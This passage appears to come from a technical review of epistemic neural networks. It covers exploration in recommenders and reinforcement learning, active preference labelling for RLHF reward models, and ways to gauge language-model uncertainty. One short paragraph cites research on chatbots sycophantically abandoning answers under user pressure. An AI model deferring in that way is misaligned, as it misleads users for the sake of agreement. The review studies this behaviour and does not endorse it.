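| Epinet with richer inputs (ENR) | 62 | 1.7 |

Exploration clearly helped on the news data, but a standard epinet took as long as an ensemble to reach the target. The epinet's average click rate over the whole run was higher, at 21.9% compared with 20.9%. With new users on the video data, the epinet was slightly worse than the ensemble for three of the four network designs. Its more reliable advantage was training time, which was five to six times shorter on the news data, although choosing an article took slightly longer.

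In the richer version, ENR, the epinet takes summaries of the user and the item, along with their product, as input instead of the last hidden layer. Zhu and Van Roy argue that the last layer has already lost much of this information. This is plausible and fits the problems with frozen features described above. However, ENR's base network also receives the richer inputs, and the study doesn't test an ensemble or greedy agent that uses them. Some of the gain could therefore come from better ordinary predictions.

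*Epinet for Content Cold Start* reports the most realistic evidence, a live test on Facebook Reels involving videos that fewer than 10,000 users have seen. Only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like, so evidence about a new video builds up slowly. The epinet, with an index of five numbers, chose the videos proposed by one of several sources. A separate system then ranked the proposals from all the sources, with a quota reserved for new content. The five-day test compared the epinet with a greedy model, in groups of about 12 million users each.

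With the epinet, the source's videos appeared on screen 17% more often. The increase was largest for the least-seen videos, while those with more views lost a little traffic. Likes per appearance rose, again mostly for the least-seen videos, and people were more likely to watch videos to the end. Gains in *watch score*, which roughly records whether someone watched at least 20 seconds or all of a shorter video, were smaller and less significant. This is odd because the epinet was trained only on watch score.

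The greedy model in this comparison lacked both the epinet and the ordinary small network beside it, which combines the user and item summaries. A fair test of exploration would keep that network and remove only the random draw. The researchers left out ensembles because of the computation they require, and they did not try a simpler form of exploration.

Both models also trained on data pooled from all the sources, and the epinet's own recommendations contributed very little of it. The researchers suggest that this did little harm because the user summaries in the two groups were different enough. But exploration is supposed to reveal which new videos are good, and pooling would have made that information available to both models. The test is good evidence that the new system beat the old one in real use, but it does not establish how much of the improvement came from estimating what the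 model had yet to learn.

Thompson sampling does not need an epinet when there are only a few options. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system that chooses among fewer than ten thumbnails for each video. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, and updates it from feedback on each thumbnail. This worked well enough to launch. Untargeted exploration, in which thumbnails were shown at random, did worse than a fixed choice on every measure.

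A uniform prior can send too much traffic to new options. If the best thumbnail has a click rate of 5%, a draw from a uniform prior beats it 95% of the time, so a new thumbnail takes nearly all the traffic until the system next updates. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) instead sets the prior so that a new option beats the current best with a probability the operator chooses. Tests on a thumbnail system with millions of users supported the method. With an epinet, operators can influence this probability only indirectly, through the scale of the prior function. But an epinet can generalise, since feedback on one video can change its estimates for similar videos and users.

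### Rewards that come many steps later

In reinforcement learning, an action can bring reward long after the agent takes it. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the *value* of each action, the total reward the agent can expect from there on, in each situation, or *state*. The DeepMind team's agent, ENN-DQN, makes these values depend on z. It draws z at the start of an episode, such as one game, and takes the action with the highest value under that z until the episode ends.

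Keeping z fixed throughout an episode lets the agent carry out a plan. Suppose a reward lies ten correct moves away, and half of all draws of z make it look worth pursuing. With a fixed z, the agent makes all ten moves in half of its episodes. If it drew a new z before every move, it would need ten favourable draws in a row, which happens on average once in 1,024 episodes.

This only works if uncertainty about a distant reward affects the values of the first few moves. ENN-DQN does this by training the value of each action towards

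r + γ × (highest value in the next state, at the same z),

where r is the immediate reward and γ, set to 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose the next state has a value of +1 for half of the draws and −1 for the rest. The action leading to it then gets a value of +0.99 or −0.99, so nearly all of the uncertainty carries over. Ten steps earlier, the values are still +0.90 and −0.90. If the target averaged over z, the action would have a value of 0 at every draw, and the agent would have no reason to go and find out.

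The team tested the same six types of agent on *bsuite*, a collection of small tasks that each measure one skill. The epinet did about as well as the ensemble with prior functions, with far less computation. The agents differed most on DeepSea, a task that requires a long chain of moves like those described earlier. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved its large versions. The hypermodel explored better than the remaining agents but failed on the hardest tasks, while dropout and the ordinary ensemble did little better than a plain DQN. As in the bandit, performance was related to joint scores on the Testbed but not to marginal scores. This is stronger evidence than the bandit result, because random networks did not generate these tasks.

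The epinet was less robust than the other agents to changes in reward size, even though the researchers rescaled its prior function using 100 random steps at the start of each task. They connect this to the epinet's sensitivity to the scale of its prior function in ordinary prediction.

Later work has also outperformed the epinet on DeepSea. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) presents HyperAgent, which uses a hypermodel as its output layer. HyperAgent learned faster than an earlier hypermodel agent, an ensemble with prior functions, and ENN-DQN, and the number of episodes it needed grew only in proportion to the number of moves per episode. The hypermodel's poor result in 2023 may therefore reflect that particular version more than hypermodels in general.

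### Building varied solutions

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule step by step. It is trained to produce each possible object with probability proportional to its reward, which gives researchers a varied set of good candidates. But it often settles on the first few good objects it finds. To counter this, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, added an epinet and drew its index once for each object.

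On an 8 × 8 grid with high rewards near its four corners, the epinet version found all four regions within 100,000 attempts, while the standard version found only those near the start. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 attempts, the epinet version was no better than the standard one. An "enhanced" version, which replaces the weighted sum of prior networks with a single network chosen at random, succeeded on the larger grid. In the published pseudocode, this choice changes at every step, so some of the benefit may come from step-by-step noise, which a fixed z avoids.

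The gains were small on larger grids. On a 64 × 64 grid, the distance from the correct distribution was 0.00040 for the standard version, 0.00038 for the epinet version and 0.00036 for the enhanced epinet version. At 128 × 128, the two epinet versions performed almost equally, and both were about 6% better than the standard version.

Muhammad and Lahlou also trained a small transformer to write strings of balanced brackets. Among 16,000 samples of length 16, it produced 260 different valid strings with an epinet and 207 without. Both versions missed more than 80% of the 1,430 valid strings of that length. At length 32, the counts were 135 and 120. The paper doesn't report how much these figures varied between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

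### Three ways that value estimates fail

Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that agents with uncertain value estimates are well supported by theory but perform inconsistently across tasks, and they identify three causes of this inconsistency.

The first problem is with *estimation*. With a standard random prior, uncertainty can disappear between clusters of data, as described earlier. They address this with the prior made of cosine waves.

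The second concerns *propagation*, the passing of uncertainty from later states to earlier ones. The agent's value is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed prior g, so the trainable network in effect learns from a modified reward:

r + γ × g(next state, z) − g(current state, z).

Suppose the real reward is 0, and for one z the prior is 2 in the current state and −1 in the next. The trainable network then has to learn from a reward of −2.99. For another z, the reward might be +2.98. These rewards are unrelated to the task, and errors in learning them spread to the values of earlier states.

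Diaz-Bone and colleagues divide the work among three networks:

- A base network learns the expected value from the real rewards alone.
- A corrector learns to cancel the prior for the states and actions the agent has already tried.
- A third network learns how much uncancelled prior the agent would meet later.

The part of the prior that remains after correction measures unfamiliarity, and the third network adds it up along the route ahead. The researchers found that exploration worked better when this network added up absolute values. If the signs are kept, a remainder of +1 followed by one of −1 adds up to almost zero, although both places are unfamiliar. For a sufficiently flexible network, the best solution under the split training with signs is also a best solution under ordinary training, so the benefit of the split comes from making that solution easier to learn.

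The third cause is in *optimization*. The target of exploration keeps moving, because places stop being unfamiliar once the agent has visited them. Networks that train for a long time on a moving target can lose their ability to adapt as more of their units become inactive. In a U-shaped maze, the exploring agent eventually stalled for this reason. The remedy is to mix fresh random weights into the third network and the exploration policy at regular intervals, but not into the base network. The stronger the mixing, the more of the maze the agent covered.

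The resulting agent, DEVOTE, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the expected value instead of using Thompson sampling. In tests with five runs per task and no reward, it explored more than every competing method in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and it matched the best competing method on DeepSea. It also earned the most reward on two harder robot tasks, again over five runs each, in which an easily earned reward leads the agent away from the real goal.

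Removing one component at a time showed that each component's importance depends on the task. The random resets mattered most in the maze, while the cosine prior and the split training mattered more for the running robot. On DeepSea, the agent sees each position as a separate symbol, so almost any random function will mark new positions. The type of prior therefore made less difference there, and success on DeepSea is weak evidence that a prior will work on a robot.

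One competing method, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ordinary prior functions, did well in the maze but gave little benefit on the other two reward-free tasks. One of these was DeepSea, where a similar method was very effective in the 2023 study. The two results do not directly conflict, because the newer test had no reward and measured the share of positions visited.

DEVOTE's results also don't support epinets specifically, because its index takes only eight values, its networks are full-sized, and the comparison includes no epinet. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that a much simpler method, *random network distillation*, has the same core. It trains one network to copy a fixed random network and rewards the agent for visiting places where the copy is still poor. The copying error is the same leftover that DEVOTE uses, with one prior instead of several. This bonus helped on DeepSea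 and with the running robot but failed in the maze, so DEVOTE's additions seem to matter.

### Caution when no new data will come

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid an action, because the agent cannot correct an overestimate during training. A standard method, SAC-N, trains an ensemble and uses the lowest value any ensemble member gives each action.

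Taking the minimum for each action separately ignores how the values depend on each other. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time. For half the draws of z, their values are +1 and −1, and for the other half they are swapped. The lowest value of each action is −1, so SAC-N assigns the policy a value of −1. But the policy's average value is 0 at every z, so there is no uncertainty about it.

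Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider the values of all the actions jointly. They place an ellipsoid around the plausible combinations and use the worst one inside it:

cautious value = πᵀμ − c × √(πᵀΣπ).

Here π lists the policy's probability of each action, μ contains the average values, Σ contains their variances and covariances across draws of z, and c sets the degree of caution. In the example, πᵀΣπ is 0, so the cautious value is 0 too. Either an ensemble or an epinet can supply μ and Σ. If the epinet's adjustments are linear in z, a formula gives both without sampling.

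The table shows results on two simulated control tasks, averaged over three kinds of recorded behaviour. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches a reference policy. The times are for LunarLander.

| Method | CartPole, 1,000 recorded steps | LunarLander, 1,000 steps | LunarLander, 100,000 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 76 | 69 | 98 | 0.35 |
| Ellipsoid from an ensemble | 79 | 97 | 104 | 0.56 |
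| Ellipsoid from epinet samples | 79 | 97 | 107 | 0.60 |
| Ellipsoid from the epinet formula | 77 | 97 | 106 | 0.10 |

The large gain on LunarLander with little data comes from using the ellipsoid, since the ensemble does equally well with it. The epinet is faster than the ensemble, but only in the version that uses the formula. With sampling, it was slightly slower. The formula requires a simpler epinet than usual, one that can express only Gaussian uncertainty about the values.

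On recorded data from five Atari games, the fast version beat SAC-N by 5 to 20 points and the ensemble ellipsoid by 1 to 3. It also beat CQL and IQL, two established methods that do not estimate epistemic uncertainty, on Seaquest and Hero, but scored below the better of the two on Breakout, Pong and Q*bert. Each game had only three runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so none of the differences from the better of CQL and IQL is clear.

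## Exploration when language models learn from human preferences

Developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to adapt chatbots to people's wishes. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns from many such choices to score answers. Developers then either train the language model to write high-scoring answers or have it write N answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N).

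Most reward models turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of four points gives 98%.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take about four years of full-time work. An epistemic neural network might reduce this work by making the scores depend on the index z. As in other active learning, the most useful labels are for pairs whose preference probability varies with z.

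The program has to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two answers' scores, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Suppose both answers score +3 on the same half of the draws of z and −3 on the other half. Their scores are always equal, so the preference probability is 50% at every z. To detect this, the program has to score both answers at the same z, as in any joint prediction.

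### Ensembles that agree too much

The first careful test on language models found no benefit. Gleave and Irving built ensembles of reward models from a small, 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained network with a new random last layer. They then fine-tuned all of each member's weights on its own bootstrapped data.

The labels were people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one a selection rule chose, up to 4,096 labels in total. Gleave and Irving tried selecting by the variance between ensemble members, by Thompson sampling, and by how close the predicted probability was to 50%. Over five runs, no rule was significantly better than random selection.

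To check the uncertainty estimates directly, the researchers trained a reward model on all the data and used it as the labeller, so that they knew the correct probabilities. The correlation between disagreement among the ensemble's members and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained 13% of the variation in error, even though the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated.

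The task may partly explain the failure. Even when trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with raters on only 62% of test comparisons, 12 points above chance. That left little room for 4,096 well-chosen labels to beat 4,096 random ones. Gleave and Irving also note that their program could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and that new pairs might have been more informative.

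Their main explanation is that the ensemble members share their pretraining. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained network, but this also keeps the members close to each other. If the pretrained features do not represent factual errors in a summary, every member will fail to detect them, and the members' agreement will wrongly suggest low epistemic uncertainty.

Later evidence mostly supports this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) finds that reward models have limited diversity when their base models were pretrained on the same data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) studies 278 models whose pretraining differed only in random starting weights and data order, seven of which were fine-tuned 14 times each. How well a model generalised depended mainly on its pretraining run, and the fine-tuning run mattered much only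 in borderline cases. An ensemble fine-tuned from one base model would miss most of that variation.

Reward models can give the same answer very different scores and still agree on every comparison. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves its training loss unchanged, so each model's scores can drift up or down as a whole. In a seemingly contrary result from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models fine-tuned from the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model gave substantially different scores to the same answers, with an average variance above 4. That variance alone doesn't show that the models disagreed about preferences.

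### An epistemic reward model and a simulated rater

Dwaracherla and colleagues got a much better result with ensemble members that share even more. They froze Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and fed its last-layer features to ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. These networks form an ensemble on a shared base, not an epinet, and the epistemic index picks one of the ten. A penalty keeps each network near its random starting weights, which preserves some of the differences between their outputs.

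The outcome probably differed partly because the program had far more options. Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate answers to each prompt, which can form 4,950 pairs, whereas Gleave and Irving's program chose from 16.

The simulated rater was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences collected by Anthropic. It agreed with about 75% of held-out human choices. Each of its choices was sampled with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Two samples for the same question matched only 62% of the time on average, so single labels were noisy.

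After every batch of 32 comparisons, the reward model trained on recent labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- *Passive exploration* takes two random answers.
- *Boltzmann exploration* uses an ordinary reward model and favours answers with high scores.
- *Infomax* takes the pair whose preference probability varies most with z.
- *Double Thompson sampling* takes two answers that each have a chance of being the best.

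### Double Thompson sampling step by step

Suppose there are five candidate answers and four equally likely values of z, with these scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | −2 | −6 |
| z = 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | −6 | −2 |
| z = 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | −2 | −6 |
| z = 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −4 | −4 |

The program chooses a pair as follows:

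1. It draws a value of z and takes the answer with the highest score. If z is 2, this is A.
2. It draws z again and takes the best answer for the new value. If z is 1, this is A again, so the program repeats the draw. If z is then 4, the answer is B.
3. It asks the rater to compare A and B.

If 30 draws all give the same answer, the program picks the second answer at random.

Suppose the rater prefers A. The first two rows gave this choice a probability of 73% and the last two gave it 27%, so by Bayes' rule the combined probability of the first two rows rises from 50% to 73%. The average score of A becomes 2.73, higher than C's, so a single label changes which answer the program would give.

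Infomax would select D and E, because the preference probability for that pair varies between 98% and 2%. The label would show which of these two bad answers is worse but provide no information about A and B. Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would usually include C, which has the highest average score but is not the best answer for any value of z.

### What the tenfold saving measures

Dwaracherla and colleagues judged each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt. The simulator compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano answers. Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting answers that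 were already clearly poor.

The passive baseline is weak for this test. Picking the best of 100 answers requires fine distinctions among the good ones, but two randomly chosen candidates are both in the top ten less than 1% of the time. Any rule that favours high-scoring answers would train the reward model on more useful comparisons, whether or not it used uncertainty estimates.

Boltzmann exploration is the fairer baseline because it favours high scores without using uncertainty. The researchers tuned its temperature, and double Thompson sampling still did much better. Online updating cannot explain this gap, since both reward models trained after every batch and the language model never changed. One remaining difference is that Boltzmann exploration used one small network, while double Thompson sampling used ten. Averaging ten networks could improve predictions by itself, but the two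 reward models had similar marginal losses after 40,000 comparisons. The epistemic model did better on joint loss under dyadic sampling. Running Boltzmann exploration on the average of the ten networks would have shown whether averaging contributed to the gap.

Adding networks helped only up to about ten, possibly because the small networks share features, which limits how much they can disagree. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate reward uncertainty. Methods that rely on frozen features did much better when the base model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. With general-purpose base models of up to four billion parameters, these methods did worse than those that adapt the network itself. No method was best in every case, and the study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce the number of labels needed.

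### Updating the language model too

In the 2024 experiment, the reward model could only choose among answers written by a fixed language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also updated the language model in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with another reward model as the rater. The language model learned by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) or a similar method, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a reward model. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen base chose which answers to compare and labelled some extra pairs for the language model to learn from.

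The SEA agent picks the best candidate answer according to one randomly drawn network, then pairs it with the answer for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. With DPO, SEA needed between a half and a fifth as many comparisons as passive online learning to reach the same win rates. Two earlier active methods, APL and XPO, helped less with larger models. APL was clearly more efficient than passive learning with one billion parameters but almost the same with 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly at the smallest size and fell short at the larger ones.

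An ablation at one billion parameters separates online updating from the choice of pairs. All of these agents gave best-of-N answers using an ensemble reward model:

| Language model | Pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | Passive | Worst of the updated versions |
| Updated | Active | Better |
| Updated, also on labels from the ensemble | Active | Best |
| Fixed, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' work | Active | Stopped improving once the reward model had converged |

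The first two rows differ only in how the agent chose pairs, so active choice helped beyond what online updating provided. But the active agent could pick high-scoring answers from a larger set, while the passive one took whatever the language model wrote. The ablation doesn't include an agent that picked answers by average score, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues also found that the best rule depends on who gives the feedback. Double Thompson sampling produced the best answers during learning, which matters if the raters are users of a live service. With paid raters, who can read poor answers without harm, choosing the most uncertain pairs led to a better final model, and SEA's mixed rule did better still. Double Thompson sampling did worse here because it tends to compare two similarly good answers, which gives DPO little to learn from.

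### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team as Dwaracherla and colleagues, moved to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 varied prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater. Their epistemic reward model has 100 trainable networks, each with its own fixed prior network, and adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the simulated rater compares the pair whose preference probability varies most across the 100 networks. This selection method, called infomax, performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better here because an improving language model writes fewer obviously poor answers.

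With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched *offline* RLHF with 200,000. The offline method collects all its answers from the original language model, trains a reward model on them once and then improves the language model. Two intermediate methods help explain the gap. *Periodic* RLHF retrains everything after every 25,600 labels, using answers from the latest model. *Online* RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels but randomly chooses which two of the 16 answers to compare.

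The full method differs from offline RLHF in at least four ways:

- The answers come from the current language model.
- The language model trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, while the offline version trains on random pairs.
- A small constant, the *affirmative nudge*, makes the training signal for every answer slightly more positive. Without it, online learning eventually collapsed unless the researchers lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version, and both remedies cost performance.
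- The epistemic model chooses which pair to ask about.

Only the last of these changes uses epistemic uncertainty. Online RLHF includes the other three, so it is the right comparison for judging the epistemic network. The full method did beat online RLHF, which is good evidence for choosing pairs actively. But the tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, so it reflects all four changes.

Even the gain over online RLHF may not come entirely from targeting what the reward model has yet to learn. In one published example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is more useful to ask about. However, the reward model had not yet seen any labels, so the variance came from random networks responding to differences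 between the answers. A simpler rule that picks the two most dissimilar answers might bring some of the same benefit, but the comparison did not include one.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would be worth a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. They fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b

to each method, where n is the number of labels, and extended both curves. For offline RLHF, this means going 5,000 times beyond the available 200,000 prompts. The result is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent b for the full method has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.9 times, the saving would be about 340-fold. The tenfold figure is a measurement, but the thousandfold one is little more than a guess about the shape of two curves.

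### Why two good answers can make a poor lesson

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), an independent group, tested these rules on a different task in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used an epistemic reward model to build preference datasets for others to train on. For each prompt, 30 open language models from 12 families wrote answers, and a large language model judged the chosen pair of answers. They then used the data to fine-tune Tulu 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and separately to train a standard reward model.

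The table gives the improvement over the starting model. The "fine-tuned" column averages four benchmarks, where differences of at least 0.008 count as significant. The threshold for the reward-model column is 0.02.

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
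| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, chosen by the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as intended, but comparing two good answers gave DPO a weak signal. The two new rules are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best answer under one draw with the worst under another, and DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible gap. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, both rules did better than random selection with 60,000.

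This result is compatible with the 2024 finding because the two studies had different goals. Dwaracherla and colleagues wanted a reward model that could pick the best of 100 answers from one language model, so it had to make fine distinctions between good answers. Melikidze and colleagues wanted data for teaching a language model directly. Their finding also depends partly on DPO, since random selection and double Thompson sampling did remarkably well with two other training methods when the datasets were large.

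Their version of infomax also differs in that it combines separate confidence ranges for the two scores and ignores whether the scores rise and fall together. If some networks scored both answers +3 and the others scored both −3, the pair would look very informative, although each network gives the two answers equal scores. The poor result for infomax is therefore weaker evidence against the DeepMind team's rule, which computes the variance of the preference itself.

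Epistemic uncertainty may contribute little to the success of these rules. The method in the bottom row of the table uses no reward model or labels and assumes that the larger Qwen model wrote the better answer. It gave the best fine-tuning result, but it did poorly for training reward models and with the other two training methods. The study does not compare the new rules with one that picks the answers with the highest and lowest average scores from the same ensemble, a comparison that would isolate the value of uncertainty.

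### Simulated raters and real ones

Gleave and Irving used choices made by people and found no reduction in the amount of preference data needed. The large reductions all come from experiments with simulated raters or language-model judges, which make learning easier in several ways.

In the experiments by Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al., the simulator's choices follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time, so a reward model can infer the third preference from the first two. Real people might prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences. Both teams made the simulator much larger than the agent's model so that the simulator's preferences would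 be hard to learn. This makes the scores more complex, but the experiments still assume that a single score per answer is enough.

The choice of rater can change the ranking of methods. When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward-model rater with GPT-4o-mini, results varied more, and APL learned quickly at first but ended up behind passive online learning.

In both DeepMind studies, the same simulator supplies the labels and decides the win rate, so a higher win rate shows that a method has learned the simulator's preferences efficiently, including any flaws in them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that such a measure can mislead. With a weak judge, language models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points. Active selection still brought no gain with models of up to seven billion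 parameters and judges from the GPT-5 family, and it made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

That study's rule picks prompts with varied answers and then pairs with a large predicted gap, so it does not test epistemic uncertainty. It did find one benefit of active selection. When a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes caused its general ability to collapse, and active selection prevented this. The stronger small models rarely had this problem.

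The difficulty remains with recorded comparisons if a model still scores the answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a selection rule that beat other active rules on Anthropic's preference data, in 50 runs with batches of 50 queries. Its gain was smaller over D-optimal design, an established method for estimating a model's weights as precisely as possible. But two reward models scored the final answers, each the best of eight candidates. In a direct test, people would both label the chosen pairs and judge the resulting answers, with online RLHF on random pairs as the baseline.

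## Joint predictions drawn from language models themselves

The reward models above needed extra networks to express what they had not learned. A language model that writes text can make a joint prediction with no addition, because it predicts each piece of text from everything before it. There are three steps:

1. Ask a question and record the probability that the model gives to an answer.
2. Put the question and that answer into the *context*, the text the model reads before predicting, and ask the question again.
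3. Multiply the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second.

This is the chain rule again, but the model now learns from its context and its weights stay fixed.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. With "yes" already in the context this rises to 0.9, and with "no" it falls to 0.15. The joint prediction is:

| | Second answer yes | Second answer no |
|---|---|---|
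| First answer yes | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| First answer no | 0.06 | 0.34 |

If the model had ignored the first answer, the cells would be 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. *Mutual information* measures how far apart the two tables are:

0.54 × ln(0.54/0.36) + 2 × 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.24) + 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.16) = 0.31 nats.

The mutual information between two successive answers is the average amount by which knowing the first reduces the entropy of the second. Here it is 0.31 nats, since the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.36 on average. It would be 0 if the first answer did not change the probabilities for the second, and 0.67 if the first determined the second.

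If a model has already learned how opinion divides, one person's answer should not change its prediction of the next person's answer, as with the rabbit-or-duck drawing. A shift of 0.31 nats therefore suggests that the model lacks some knowledge.

### When copying looks like ignorance

Language models also tend to repeat what is in their context. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people will say "yes" to a question of taste, so it has nothing to learn, but it repeats the previous answer 75% of the time and otherwise draws a new answer at the 60% rate. Its probability of "yes" is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90 after a "yes" and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 after a "no". These are the same probabilities as before, so they give the same table and the same mutual information, and we can't distinguish copying from ignorance by any calculation on the table.

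A related problem is that the model generated the first answer itself, whereas the two people in the rabbit-and-duck example were independent witnesses. The model's own guess is no evidence about the world, so the shift in its predictions is informative only if the model treats that answer as coming from another source.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried repeated prompting on ordinary text, one token at a time. A small model reads a passage that ends "Vänern is the largest lake in" and lists its most likely next tokens. Each of these tokens is then used in a separate prompt, which contains the passage followed by that token, a marker that starts a new document, and the passage again. A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the token. It should copy less after "Vänern is", which has many natural continuations.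 The score is the lowest entropy of the model's prediction across these prompts.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in free text, so a larger model stood in for them. The researchers took tokens on which the small model was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They then checked whether the score separated the tokens on which the larger model was nearly certain from those on which it was about as uncertain as the small one. The table gives the probability that a score ranks one token of each kind in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing:

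| Small model | Larger model | Small model's entropy alone | Repeated prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The test provides some information for LLaMA but none for Pythia. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, removing the document marker lowered the result from 0.68 to 0.56, no better than entropy alone. This fits the point about sources, since the marker makes the first answer look like part of another document.

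A simple linear classifier trained on LLaMA 7B's internal values scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same kind of task. The model therefore contains much more information about the type of its uncertainty than repeated prompting extracts. But training the classifier requires the larger model's predictions, and the task excludes tokens on which the larger model was only moderately certain. Including them lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 85% to about 75%.

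They also showed that a transformer can learn to copy answers from its context selectively. They trained a small one on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with answers redrawn at random each time. A question sometimes appeared twice in the same context. After training, the model copied an answer only for the fixed questions, whether or not that answer was correct.

Chatbots can also go along with an answer in the conversation out of deference to the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates deference from doubt by asking each question many times in fresh conversations and computing the entropy of the answers before putting pressure on the model. If a model gave the same answer every time but abandons it under pressure, doubt is an unlikely explanation. However, this entropy is a marginal measure, so it cannot show whether a model that varied its answers was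 ignorant or was choosing among several good ones.

### Training on pairs of answers

The pair training that Johnson and colleagues propose deals with copying directly, because copying one real answer when it does not help to predict the other raises the training loss. For text, they use the ratio

confidence = P(answer) / P(same answer again, after seeing it once).

The ratio cancels out uncertainty about wording. A true sentence may have a very low probability just because there are many ways to phrase the same claim, but this lowers both probabilities in the ratio alike.

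They tested this on a transformer with 19 million parameters, trained to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits came up often in training and later ones rarely. These are some of its statements about digit 2,506, which it had not learned:

| Statement | Probability at first | After seeing it once | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's spelled S E V E N" | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 |
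| "That is spelled with 5 letters" | 0.51% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| "Sure, that's six" | 0.82% | 3.2% | 0.25 |
| "That's the number six" | 0.96% | 3.3% | 0.29 |
| "That's an even number" | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |

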